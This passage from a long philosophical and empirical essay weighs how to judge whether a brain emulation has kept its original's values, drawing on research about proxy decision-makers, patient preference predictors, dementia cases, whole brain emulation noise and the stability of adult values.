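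Railton admits in a footnote that a harder version of the problem remains. Giving people an ideal adviser's knowledge and abilities may disturb the psychology one hoped to measure. He compares this to surveys, which can change people's preferences just by making them reflect, and thinks it calls for caution rather than scepticism.

With an emulation, informing the original could severely disturb the values we want to consult. Let V be Ana's values at the scan, and V(I) her values after she has taken in information I. We want Ana to judge the emulation by V, but she can only judge it by V(I). If I contains almost nothing, V(I) is nearly the same as V, but Ana may condemn a change she misunderstood. If I contains everything the emulation has read, heard and gone through since the scan, V(I) may be almost the same as the emulation's values. Ana would then approve of nearly any emulation, including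 one spoiled by a year of flattery, so someone who controls I can largely control the result.

One remedy is to make Ana's beliefs more accurate, keep her ultimate values, and run the decision again. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* proposes something like this for the glass of bleach. This works for bleach, but it is much harder with an opinion such as "a pig's pain matters as much as a dog's", which could be a belief, a value or a bit of both. Armstrong and Mindermann's result also means that nobody can separate Ana's values from the rest of her mind just by watching what she does.

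A more practical precaution would be to ask Ana twice, first when she knows only the facts about the emulation's values and conduct, and again after she has heard its arguments. If she rejects the emulation the first time and accepts it the second, the testers at least know that the arguments changed her answer. The order in which she gets the information might also matter. Railton suggests that one could work out what A+ would want through a series of small changes in belief, but concedes that it is "a big 'if'" whether their order makes no difference.

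### Experiences nobody can assess in advance

Some information can't be conveyed in a briefing. The philosopher L. A. Paul, whose idea of transformative experience came up in connection with brain stimulation, asks readers to imagine having a single chance to become a vampire. Friends who have already become vampires say that it is marvellous and that no human can understand what it is like. People can't decide by imagining how much they would like it, because they can't imagine being a vampire and their tastes would change if they became one.

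Ana has less to go on than the would-be vampire, because nobody has lived as an emulation and can tell her what it is like. But experience doesn't always make people better judges. The same commenter observes that a version of you addicted to heroin would approve of heroin, but that is no reason to supply it. The vampires' enthusiasm is suspect for a similar reason.

Paul's problem is also most serious for someone who wants to know how good a life would be for the person living it. Ana is judging the emulation's values, which show largely in how it treats other people. She can object to an emulation that cheats its clients without knowing how it feels to think a thousand times faster.

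Ana will find it hard to judge a change in the emulation's values when the reason for it is an experience she hasn't had. Suppose engineers have deleted the emulation several times and restored it from a backup, and it has come to think that deleting an emulation with a recent backup is no worse than interrupting someone's afternoon. This sounds callous to Ana. It may be, or she may be like someone who has never slept and is horrified to hear that people lose consciousness every night. She might not be able to tell which, even with more facts and more time to think.

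### A better copy that is not the same

Suppose Ana admires people who live simply and give away half of what they earn, but doesn't think she is obliged to do the same. She has thought about it for years and has always concluded that a tenth is enough for her, and more reflection would not change her mind. Because of a mistake in the scan, her emulation believes it must give half, and it does so gladly.

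Before the scan destroys Ana's brain, the testers describe the emulation to her, based on a trial reconstruction. She is delighted and says that it is a better person than she is, so it passes the approval standard. But it fails the choice standard, because she would give a tenth in the same circumstances. It also fails the endorsement standard, because on reflection she would stand by giving a tenth, while it stands by giving a half.

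The original's approval can't be enough for an emulation to have kept her values. Ana might feel the same admiration for her colleague Ben, who already gives half. If her approval were enough, an emulation of Ben would have kept Ana's values even though nothing in it came from her. She would be choosing a worthy successor instead of preserving her own values.

On Parfit's account too, improvement can separate a later self from an earlier one as thoroughly as corruption can. Parfit counts the conversion of a pleasure-seeking Italian youth into St Francis among the changes that weaken the links between a person's earlier and later selves. Parfit also imagines a winner of the Nobel Peace Prize who confesses at ninety to having injured a policeman in a drunken brawl at twenty. The winner may no longer deserve punishment, because the links to that younger self are so weak. Yet the young Russian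 is unlikely to have asked his wife to guard against changes for the better.

If Ana had to approve of the emulation as a continuation of herself, and not merely as a good person, she would need some other way to tell which changes still count as hers. The other three standards are attempts to provide one.

### A good argument that the original rejects

Now suppose Ana gives to a shelter for stray dogs. Her parents raise pigs, and she has never seen anything wrong with that. After two years her emulation moves its donations from the shelter to a campaign against pig farming. It reasons from things Ana believes. She thinks it is wrong to cause an animal serious pain without a very good reason, and she accepts that pigs can suffer as much as dogs. She also refuses to favour her relatives at work, because she thinks being fond of someone is no excuse for treating others unfairly. The emulation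 concludes that her fondness for dogs doesn't justify treating the two animals differently, and that cheaper bacon is not a very good reason for causing pigs serious pain.

Ana, as she was at the scan, reads in a summary that her copy has turned against her parents' livelihood. She rejects the change at once. Further facts about pigs don't help, since she already knew that they suffer and had simply never connected that with the rest of her views. If her verdict is final, then under the approval standard her copy can be faithful to her only if it never corrects this oversight. The same problem would arise on a larger scale if a slave owner's emulation came to see slavery as a crime.

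Letting her hear the whole argument might win her over, but it would also help a clever emulation with a bad argument. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, suggests a useful middle course, which is to require that advice be justifiable, at least in principle, to the person who receives it. If that person could not follow the justification, someone they have good reason to trust must be able to. Shemmer bases this requirement on the case of an ideal adviser who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence allows but does not require, and who now wants the original to convert too. Converting would be unreasonable from the original's point of view.

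The emulation's view of pig farming would probably pass, because Ana already accepts every premise. A religious conversion would not, and neither would indifference to other people caused by a faulty component, which also fails because of its cause. The condition doesn't require Ana to give in. She may keep rejecting the argument out of loyalty to her parents, and the testers could still record that the emulation had a case she ought to have taken seriously. But they would then be relying on what she could reasonably accept rather than on what she would in fact approve of.

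It can still make sense to prefer the strict rule. Parfit sees no general reason to expect people to become either wiser or less wise with age, and remarks that many poets choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. Suppose a change of values has probability p of being an improvement worth G, and is otherwise a corruption that does harm L. Blocking every change is better than allowing every change if (1 − p)L > pG. If seven changes in ten are improvements worth 3 each, and the other three do harm of 10 each, the expected harm per change is 3 and the expected gain is 2.1. A person about to give a copy great power could accept having their opinions frozen for that reason, while knowing that some of them are probably wrong.

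The young Russian might have made the same calculation, but he wrote a poor rule. Suppose he had kept his ideals, but learned in middle age that peasants with small plots were losing them to moneylenders. He asks his wife to revoke the document so that he can put the land in a trust for the peasants. Her promise forbids it, although the young man would surely have agreed to the change. A better rule would have had her refuse only the requests that he would have rejected when he was young, even if he had known the reasons for them. She would then have to work out what her young husband would have said, and spouses often get this wrong when doctors ask them what a patient would have wanted.

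## Patients who can no longer decide: how well others predict what a person would approve

If the scan destroys Ana's brain, nobody can ask her whether she approves of her emulation, so someone else has to predict her answer. Hospitals have the same problem with patients who are unconscious or have advanced dementia. A proxy, usually a relative, speaks for the patient, and researchers have measured how often proxies correctly predict what the patient would want.

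A hospital proxy usually has to accept or refuse a treatment, whereas Ana's proxies would have to judge a whole set of values. Most patients who need a proxy also can't argue their case, but an emulation would talk to Ana's friends in her voice, remember details of their lives, and probably want them to decide in its favour.

### Substituted judgment

Under the rule of substituted judgment, a proxy should decide as the patient would have decided. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits the rule into a factual question (what the patient would choose in the present circumstances if they were able to) and a moral claim (that the proxy ought to choose the same). The usual justification is respect for the patient's former autonomy.

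The main alternative to substituted judgment is to decide in the patient's best interests, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes as choosing whatever best promotes their overall well-being. The patient's preferences matter under both rules, but the rules can conflict. If a Jehovah's Witness is bleeding to death, a doctor who thinks only of the patient's health would give a blood transfusion, but a proxy using substituted judgment would refuse it, even if the proxy thought the religious objection was nonsense.

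Ana's proxies could easily confuse the two rules. Suppose her emulation has forgiven the business partner she held a grudge against, and her brother accepts the emulation because forgiving people is healthier. He may be right about that, but Ana might have been furious at the change, and he has judged what is good for people instead of what she would have approved.

### How often proxies are right

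Researchers can't find out what an unconscious patient wants, so they test proxies on imaginary cases. They ask people who can still make their own decisions what treatment they would want in various scenarios, and separately ask their proxies to guess the answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies of this kind. Together the studies covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and proxies, according to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, and produced 19,526 pairs of answers. In more than 90% of the scenarios, the patient would need the treatment to stay alive.

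The proxies were right 68% of the time. Proxies the patients had chosen did no better than other next of kin, and talking about treatment beforehand didn't help either. *I Wish I Knew*, an article about older couples, adds that such conversations seem only to make proxies less likely to say they don't know. If the same is true of Ana's friends, long talks with her before the scan could make them more confident but no more accurate.

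Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) say in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* that proxies do only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* goes further and calls proxies no more reliable than chance, which is wrong if chance means a coin toss, since a coin would be right half the time. But beating a coin toss is a low standard. If 70% of people would refuse a ventilator in some scenario, a stranger who always guesses "refuse" will be right 70% of the time. Earp and colleagues think a formula using facts such as age and sex might well predict better than most relatives. Knowing Ana for thirty years may therefore add surprisingly little to the accuracy of a proxy's guess.

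One reason people mispredict a patient's wishes is that they use their own as a guide. In *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2019) asked 153 people in relationships to make hypothetical end-of-life decisions for themselves and to predict their partner's. They expected their partner to decide much as they would. A larger study, reported in Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026), asked nearly 6,000 people what a proxy should choose for an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment themselves recommended it more often.

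Asking several proxies would help if their mistakes were independent. If each proxy is right 68% of the time, the majority of three would be right about 76% of the time, and the majority of five about 81%. But Ana's friends have probably heard the same stories about her and share many opinions with her and with one another, so the gain would be smaller.

### How steady the patients' own answers are

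Patients change their minds too, which limits how accurate any proxy can be. Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences*, found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same in 17 of 24 studies. But Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, found that at least half of the patients changed their goals or preferences in 10 of 25 studies.

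The two reviews conflict less than they seem to. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and found more instability in studies that asked more often. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed their answers was about 7 percentage points higher for each additional round of questions. Inconsistent answering alone could produce this pattern. If patients give an untypical answer one time in ten, 18% will seem to change their minds when asked twice and 52% when asked seven times, even though nobody's underlying preference has changed.

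Some changes are clearly more than noise, though. Murali and colleagues cite a study in which patients who felt hopeless were more likely to shift towards preferring comfort over longer life, and another in which patients who misunderstood their prognosis moved towards aggressive treatment. Healthier people's preferences may be steadier over longer periods. Lou, Bern-Klug and Liu (2021), in *Change of Health and Change of Preferences on Life-Sustaining Treatment*, followed 5,646 older Americans who had reported at least twice whether their living will limited treatment. Only 700 (12%) changed their preference over eight years.

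The approval standard partly avoids the problem of changing preferences, because it depends on what Ana would approve of at the time of the scan. But she may be frightened or unusually hopeful that week because her brain is about to be destroyed. It would be better to ask her several times over the preceding months and record how much her answers vary.

### A model trained on the patient's own words

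Because proxies are often wrong, some ethicists want to give them a computer's prediction of what the patient would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* traces the idea to 2007 and credits Annette Rid and David Wendler with a formal proposal in 2014. They would survey many people about imaginary medical situations and use the results to predict a patient's preferences from facts such as age, education and religion. Critics objected that this treats patients as members of a group and ignores their own reasons.

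Earp and colleagues responded in 2024 with a personalised version. Engineers would further train an ordinary language model on a patient's emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires, ideally with the patient's permission. Doctors could then ask the model what the patient would want. The proposal opens with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state who left no instructions. Her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to keep feeding her through a tube. Even if most women her age would refuse tube feeding, a model trained on her writing might predict that she would want it. The model would also estimate how certain she would be and how much influence she would want her family to have.

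The closest thing to a test is a Swiss study by Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*. It used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The best model was right 70.6% of the time, and all three models, including one that used only demographic facts, predicted more accurately than the participants' partners. However, the study covered only this one question, and the models were trained on survey answers instead of the participants' own writing.

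In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues answered their critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, but they had not yet completed and formally tested a prototype of their own. They drew encouragement from Park's replicas of 1,052 people, and wrote that an accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most human proxies achieve. This comparison is unfair to the proxies, because the replicas' score is corrected for people's own inconsistency and the proxies' 68% is not. The replicas' uncorrected score was almost the same as the proxies', so the large advantage disappears. The two uncorrected scores still aren't strictly comparable, because the replicas had more answers to choose from than a proxy who says yes or no.

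Georg Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, warned that a personalised language model might fall back on the most common view in its original training data. Peng's digital twins, which resembled a generic model more than the people they were modelled on, suggest that this is a serious risk. Earp and colleagues consider it a technical problem that depends on how engineers do the extra training. Others doubt that social media posts show what people really value, since users often present a polished version of themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that people also do this when they discuss future treatment with their families. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticises predictors for ignoring the setting, timing and relationships involved in real decisions.

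Predictions are also hard to check. An unconscious patient can't confirm one, and a patient who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Earp and colleagues suggest testing predictions on people who can still decide, including some who are close to losing that ability.

One of their critics, Schwan, asked what the model should predict. Suppose a patient always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. A model could predict another refusal, or it could predict what best fits the patient's deeper values. Earp and colleagues prefer the second. That is humane, but it makes the tests less useful, because researchers score predictions against what people say they would choose. A prediction that correctly discounted the fear of needles would be marked wrong. For Ana, the distinction is between predicting her gut reaction to the emulation and predicting what she would conclude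 once suitably informed. The approval standard requires predicting her informed conclusion, but the research on proxies mostly measures something closer to predicting gut reactions.

### Margo

Even a perfect prediction of what someone would have approved may conflict with what they want now. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. She carried a mystery novel around but opened it at a different place each day, and she painted nearly the same picture over and over. She seemed to Firlik to be one of the happiest people he had ever known.

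In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that years earlier, when Margo was fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure, and she is enjoying her life.

Dworkin distinguishes two kinds of interest. Experiential interests are interests in having enjoyable experiences, and Margo still has plenty of those. Critical interests come from a person's convictions about what makes their life as a whole good. Dworkin thinks Margo can no longer form such convictions, because she has lost her sense of her life as a whole, but that the ones she formed earlier still count. He concludes that treating the pneumonia would violate her autonomy, though he concedes there might be other good reasons to treat her.

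Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected in 1995 that many people do not care much about giving their lives an overall shape. People may also sign such documents knowing little about dementia, and Margo might never have imagined that she could be so content. She can't learn from the experience and revise her instructions, as a competent person could. Dresser would therefore put the patient's present interests first.

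Agnieszka Jaworska took a third position in 1999. She argued that to value something, a person needs to think it is worth caring about and that they would be making a mistake if they stopped. They don't need to remember their life story or see it as a whole. Many people in the earlier stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this way, even if they need help to act on their values. In Jaworska's view, such patients still have a claim to live by their present values. Margo's case then depends on whether she merely enjoys her painting or thinks it matters.

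The earlier Margo's approval is easy to predict because she wrote down her answer, but it is hard to decide how much authority that answer has. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* draws a related distinction between predicting a patient's preferences about a future condition and predicting the preferences of the future person who will be in it. People who use a predictor must decide for themselves which of these it should predict.

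An emulation would usually pass Jaworska's test easily. If Ana's emulation has given up her ideals but can explain why its new life is worthwhile, it has at least as good a claim to make its own decisions as a patient in early dementia, but that doesn't make its values Ana's. Present wishes matter most when we decide how to treat Margo or the emulation, while the approval standard depends on what the earlier person would have thought of the values they now have. Someone could give Margo the antibiotics and still accept that the woman who signed the document would have hated what she became. Similarly, Ana's friends could report that she would disapprove of her emulation without consenting to its deletion.

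People don't always follow written instructions, either. Some patients in the vignettes that Psychiatric News described had directives requesting life-sustaining treatment, the opposite of Margo's. Respondents were still 18.6 percentage points less likely to recommend the treatment if the patient had dementia. They may have assumed that life with dementia couldn't be worth much. Ana's friends might similarly assume that life as software is worth little, or that it is worth a lot, whatever she wrote before the scan.

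### Which changes make someone seem a different person

Friends who met Ana's emulation might judge whether it still seemed like her, rather than predict what she would approve. Strohminger and Nichols (2015) studied what such impressions depend on. They recruited 248 people, mostly spouses, from online support groups for three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia can make people dishonest, tactless or indifferent to others. Alzheimer's disease is best known for destroying memory, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis mainly affects movement.

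The participants rated how much the patient had changed on 15 moral traits, such as honesty and loyalty, and 15 traits with little connection to morality, such as creativity and humour. They also reported symptoms, including memory loss, and answered four questions about identity. For one of these, they rated from 1 to 5 how far the patient was "still the same person underneath". The average was 4.2 for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, 3.4 for Alzheimer's and 3.0 for frontotemporal dementia, although the three diseases disrupted daily life about equally.

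When Strohminger and Nichols analysed all the changes together, moral change was by far the best predictor of how much someone seemed like a different person. An increase of one standard deviation in moral change went with an increase of 0.73 standard deviations in perceived identity change, compared with 0.15 for loss of language. Memory loss and changes in the non-moral traits had no measurable effect.

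The same people rated both the patient's morals and the patient's identity, so the link may be weaker than it looks. A wife who feels that she is living with a stranger may remember her husband as kinder than he was. Still, the result is fairly reassuring about dangerous emulations, because relatives seem most alert to moral change, which matters most for safety. It also suggests that they could overlook other serious faults in copying. If Ana's emulation were as warm as she was but had lost ten years of memories, her friends might still feel that it was her, even though it might trust a man she had learned not to trust.

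These diseases presumably make few people more honest or compassionate, so the study provides little evidence about changes for the better. Other experiments have tested such changes directly. In 2015 Kevin Tobia used the story of Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose friends said he was "no longer Gage" after an iron rod went through his brain. Some participants read that the accident made a kind man cruel, and others read that it made a cruel man kind. Those who read about the improvement were more inclined to regard him as the same person.

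George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe (2014) found a similar pattern in judgments about the "true self". When participants thought someone had changed for the better, they tended to think that the person's true self had emerged. Their own values affected which changes they considered good. When a man felt attracted to other men but believed that this was wrong, liberals were more likely than conservatives to think that the attraction reflected his true self.

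### Letting family and friends certify an emulation

Friends with this bias may be too quick to accept an emulation that is kinder than Ana was. Two friends with different politics could recognise the "real" Ana in different emulations, even if both are honest and careful.

Suppose a hundred people have destructive scans, and ten of them would have disapproved of their emulations. Their families decide which emulations to certify, and are right 68% of the time whether or not the original person would have approved.

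| | Family accepts | Family rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Original would approve (90) | 61 | 29 |
| Original would disapprove (10) | 3 | 7 |

Certification cuts the share of unacceptable emulations from 10% to about 5%, but it also rejects nearly a third of the good ones. The three unacceptable emulations that pass are unlikely to be a random selection. If families are lenient towards improvements, those three will tend to be emulations that seem nicer than their originals.

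Before the scan, while Ana can still answer, testers could measure how well her friends predict what she would approve. They could describe several imaginary emulations to her, record which ones she approves of, and ask each friend to predict her answers. Some of the emulations should be kinder than she is or share a friend's politics, since friends are likely to mispredict her answers about those. The testers could put the same questions to strangers who know only her age and occupation, and to a model trained on her emails. A friend who predicts no better than the strangers shouldn't have a vote.

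Friends who have a vote should judge from a written description of the emulation's values and conduct before they speak to it, because hearing Ana's voice would make it harder to ask what she would have thought. Their objections would also deserve more weight than their approval. If her sister insists that Ana was never this cold, engineers have a reason to look for a fault. If her sister says "it's really her", that could mean only that the emulation is kind and tells Ana's old jokes.

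## The 2008 emulation roadmap: staying within the range of what the original might have become

The range standard compares Ana's emulation with the people Ana could have become. If her sister insists that Ana was never this cold, she is comparing the emulation with the Ana she remembers. The coldness may not be a copying fault, because Ana might have grown colder herself over the same period.

Sandberg and Bostrom suggest something similar in their 2008 roadmap. They expect noise and chaos to make emulations differ from one another and from the original, and they accept this as long as each one behaves "within the range of what one would expect from the original" under the same noise or chaos. They don't discuss values at this point, but the idea extends easily to values.

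### Noise, chaos and a softer definition

In a footnote, Sandberg and Bostrom explain why they need this allowance. Their formal definition of simulation requires more than matching outputs. The copy's internal state X(t) must also stay close to the original's state x(t):

X(0) = x(0) + ε₂ and |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁.

The two states may start a small distance ε₂ apart, but must then stay within ε₁ of each other.

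Chaotic systems fail this definition because tiny differences between the original and the copy grow. If a difference of one millionth doubled at every step, it would exceed 1 after 20 steps. Even a copy with exactly the right rule would soon exceed the tolerance if its starting state were slightly off. Since a network of three neurons can already be chaotic, Sandberg and Bostrom find it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics and that nobody can strictly simulate it. Even Ana would not count as a simulation of herself, because if we could rewind her to breakfast and move a few ions, her brain would soon be in a different state.

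Brains are noisy, and people can think despite the noise. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that a "softer" definition of emulation may be possible, in which the model's errors are smaller than the brain's noise. In practice, nobody could then distinguish the copy from one of the ways the original might have developed.

The direction of the errors matters as well as their size. Suppose random noise moves some quantity in Ana's brain up or down by 1 unit a day, and a modelling error pushes the copy's value up by 0.1 units every day. After 100 days, the noise has typically moved the quantity by about 10 units (√100), and the error has also moved it by 10. After 10,000 days, the noise has typically moved it by about 100 units and the error by 1,000. Many quantities in the brain return to a normal level, which would stop the error from building up. But where nothing corrects it, an error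 ten times smaller than the daily noise can eventually take the copy out of range. The softer definition therefore needs a time limit, or a separate limit on errors that all point the same way.

Programmers who simulate networks of neurons already use a similar test. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes how researchers checked a new method of building such networks. They ran the old program several times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random processes, and measured how much the results varied. They then compared the old program's results with the new one's. The differences between the programs were about as large as those between reruns, so they concluded that the new method had added no variability. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (2025) reports a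 simpler check on a model of a fruit fly's brain. Researchers compared each neuron's average firing rate over ten trials in two simulators. This is less informative, because averages can match even if one simulator's results vary far more than the other's. Both tests also require rerunning the original, which nobody can do with Ana.

### Scale separation

An emulation leaves out some of the brain's finest detail, so the range standard works only if the missing detail makes no more difference than noise would. This depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that larger-scale behavior doesn't depend on the exact details at a much smaller scale. Physicists can predict how a laser's light behaves without following every atom, and a program that emulates an old computer can copy its logic and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent water has no such separation, so predicting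 the large swirls requires simulating the small ones.

In the brain, the separation might occur at the synapses, where a simple rule could replace the detailed chemistry, or between individual molecules and their overall concentrations. Most experts at the 2007 workshop behind the roadmap thought an emulation would need a level of detail between the firing of neurons and the chemistry inside them. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no suitable scale exists.

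*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* also acknowledges that stimulating a single neuron can influence a decision about what the senses detect. The range standard can tolerate small details that change individual outcomes, provided they don't change the probabilities. For example, one misfiring neuron might determine whether Ana orders soup today without affecting how often she orders it.

Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026) directly challenges this assumption. It argues that computation in the brain is "scale-inseparable", meaning that causes run through ion channels, neurons, circuits and the whole brain at once, so changing the physical details changes the computation. It proposes that the brain works this way because tight coupling between scales saves energy. If this is right, simplifying the chemistry could change Ana's probabilities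 as well as which lunch she picks. But the argument is about how brains are organised in general, and it doesn't show how much behaviour would change if a model left out a particular detail.

To find out, Sandberg and Bostrom propose that researchers build a "gold standard" model at the highest possible resolution, then simplify it until they notice an effect. For Ana's values, they would look for effects such as broken promises and lost sympathy, which a simplified model of a worm or fly could not show.

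### Random differences and the slot machine

In *Misbehaving Machines*, the philosopher Corry Shores (2011) thinks noise is a more serious problem than Sandberg and Bostrom do. Shores cites evidence that the brain's noise is what the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot called "wild". In wild noise, extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would predict, and one event can affect others long afterwards. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an ordinary random number generator to imitate the brain's noise well enough. Shores doubts this, and argues that even a perfect copy might soon differ greatly from its original. Trying to emulate a particular person could then produce someone else.

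Shores compares this to copying a slot machine. Should the copy pay out on exactly the same pulls as the original, or should it be equally unpredictable and produce its own results? The question is puzzling for anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but much less so for somebody who cares only about values, just as a casino replacing a broken machine needs only the same odds.

Large random variations would affect the original too. If Ana's life could have gone in very different directions, the range of people she might have become is wide, and an emulation that diverges from her isn't necessarily faulty. But a wider range also makes staying within it weaker evidence that the emulation is accurate.

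### Comparing possible lives

To state the range standard formally, let s be Ana's state at the scan, and let the environment e be everything that reaches her brain from her body and the outside world over a given period. A path γ is one complete course her choices, desires and judgments might take during that period. Given s and e, Ana follows γ with probability P(γ|s,e), and her emulation follows it with probability Q(γ|s,e).

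The weak version of the standard requires only that the emulation's actual path is one Ana could have taken, so that P(γ|s,e) is greater than zero. The strong version compares the two distributions:

½ Σ |P(γ|s,e) − Q(γ|s,e)| ≤ ε for every environment e in a chosen set.

The sum runs over all the paths. The choice standard uses the same measure of distance for the options in a single situation. The strong version is also much like the choice standard applied to whole histories, because a copy that matched Ana's choice probabilities after every possible history would follow each sequence of choices as often as she would. But a path includes what Ana wants and thinks as well as what she does.

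García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, propose a very similar criterion for models of brain activity. They want a model to preserve the distribution of future paths, given the current state and an input that an experimenter controls, such as brain stimulation. They demonstrate the importance of the input with a family of simple systems:

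dx = [−(ax³ − cx − d) + bu] dt + σ dW

The state x tends to settle at one of two points, whose positions depend on a, c and d. The last term adds random noise, u is an outside push, and b is how strongly the system responds to that push. Without a push, u is zero and b drops out of the equation, so two systems that differ only in b will behave alike until something pushes them.

Suppose that a and c are 1, d is 0 and there is very little noise, so the resting places are at −1 and 1. Let −1 stand for an honest Ana, 1 for a corrupt one, and u for a steady temptation. The system leaves the honest state if bu is greater than about 0.385. Under a temptation of 0.6, an Ana with b = 0.5 stays honest because bu is 0.3, but a copy with b = 1 becomes corrupt because bu is 0.6. No amount of watching them both in quiet jobs would have revealed this difference. One equation greatly simplifies a person,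 but it shows why the chosen environments should include temptations.

### A hundred costly promises

Suppose Ana keeps 90% of her promises when they turn out to be inconvenient, and this rate would not have changed over the period in question. Her emulation promises to help a friend move house, then gets a better offer and breaks the promise. Ana does this one time in ten, so a single broken promise is well within the range of what she might have done.

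Now suppose the emulation makes 100 such promises and keeps 80. Ana would keep 90 on average, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so the emulation falls short by more than three standard deviations. Ana might have broken any one of the promises the emulation broke, but she would keep 80 or fewer only about once in 500 attempts.

The weak version of the standard can't detect the problem, because Ana could have broken those same 20 promises. She could even have broken all 100, although the probability is 1 in 10¹⁰⁰. Excluding improbable sequences wouldn't help, because every particular sequence is improbable. Even the most likely one, in which she keeps every promise, has a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Staying within the range is therefore not enough, and the frequencies have to match as well.

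In practice, the evidence would be less clear. The calculation assumes that the promises are independent, but a bad month can lead someone to break several. If the promises came in ten groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.2 between promises in the same group, the standard deviation would be about 5, and 80 would be only two standard deviations below the expected 90. The calculation also assumes that we know Ana's true rate. If the 90% came from a record of just 50 promises, the gap of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of nearly 6 points, even with independent promises.

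Two very different people can also have the same average. One version of Ana might break about a tenth of her promises in any future. Another might have a 90% chance of staying completely reliable and a 10% chance of becoming a cheat who keeps none. Averaged over their possible futures, both keep 90%. If an emulation broke all 100 promises, its behavior would be virtually impossible for the first Ana but unsurprising for the second.

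### How much adults' values change

Psychologists usually measure values by asking people how important things like helpfulness, success, tradition or power are to them. They then correlate people's answers from different times. A correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept their position relative to everyone else. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that correlations in earlier studies averaged 0.75 over six weeks and 0.56 over one to two years.

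Few people change their values much in six weeks, so the first figure probably reflects mostly inconsistent answers. Dividing 0.56 by 0.75 gives about 0.75 as an estimate of how stable the underlying values are over one to two years. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different studies.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) covers a much longer period, using surveys of 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers whose average age was 28 in 1999 and 46 at the last survey. Correlations between surveys three and a half years apart ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. About 45% of the variation in the ratings came from individuals changing their answers over time, rather than from differences between people. Some of this must be inconsistency, since steady trends over the 18 years explained only about 5% of the variation.

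The average changes were small. On a scale from 0 to 8, the importance of social order, politeness and tradition rose from 4.67 to 5.16, and the importance of helping others and protecting the environment rose from 6.19 to 6.41. But individual changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and the activists differed considerably in how their values changed. In the Dutch study, which covered 10,860 adults over up to 11 years, younger people's values changed more.

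In an Australian study that Smallenbroek and colleagues cite, the value people placed on power changed the most over two years, with a correlation of only 0.26. Self-direction was the most stable, at 0.58. Inconsistent answers probably account for some of the change, but anyone thinking of giving an emulation power would be unwise to assume that if it has no interest in power today, it will have none in two years.

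### Whether people can predict their own changes

Testers might ask Ana before the scan how much she expects to change, but she would probably underestimate it. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults to rate the importance of ten basic values. Some participants also gave the ratings they would have given ten years earlier, and the others predicted their ratings ten years ahead. At every age, people predicted less change over the next decade than people ten years older reported over the previous one. The gap was smaller for older participants but still present among those over 50.

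Since the researchers didn't follow anyone for ten years, faulty memories could explain the gap between remembered and predicted change. They checked this for personality, using a separate survey that had measured the same 3,808 Americans twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52. In their own study, the agreement with people's current personality was 0.51 for the personality they remembered and 0.65 for the one they predicted. This suggests that people remembered about the right amount of change and predicted too little, but the researchers did no such check for values.

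Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, points out another problem. People may expect to change without knowing in which direction. If Ana's rating of honesty is equally likely to rise or fall by a point, predicting no change will never be more than one point wrong, whereas predicting a rise will be two points wrong half the time. Quoidbach and colleagues partly addressed this by asking another 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person", without asking in what way. People still expected less change than others remembered, but Jarrett's objection still applies to predictions about values.

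More recent evidence is mixed. In *Personality traits are less stable than people think*, Wright, Krämer and colleagues (2026) asked 887 Americans how much various characteristics change over a lifetime. The participants expected personality to change less than almost anything else on the list. But in data from 166,971 people in four countries, average personality changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often more. The participants' beliefs were about people in general, however, and about personality rather than values. *Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) is more favourable to people's predictions. Young adults in that study said they had become more open and outgoing but expected to stay as they were, which is roughly what happens to the average person.

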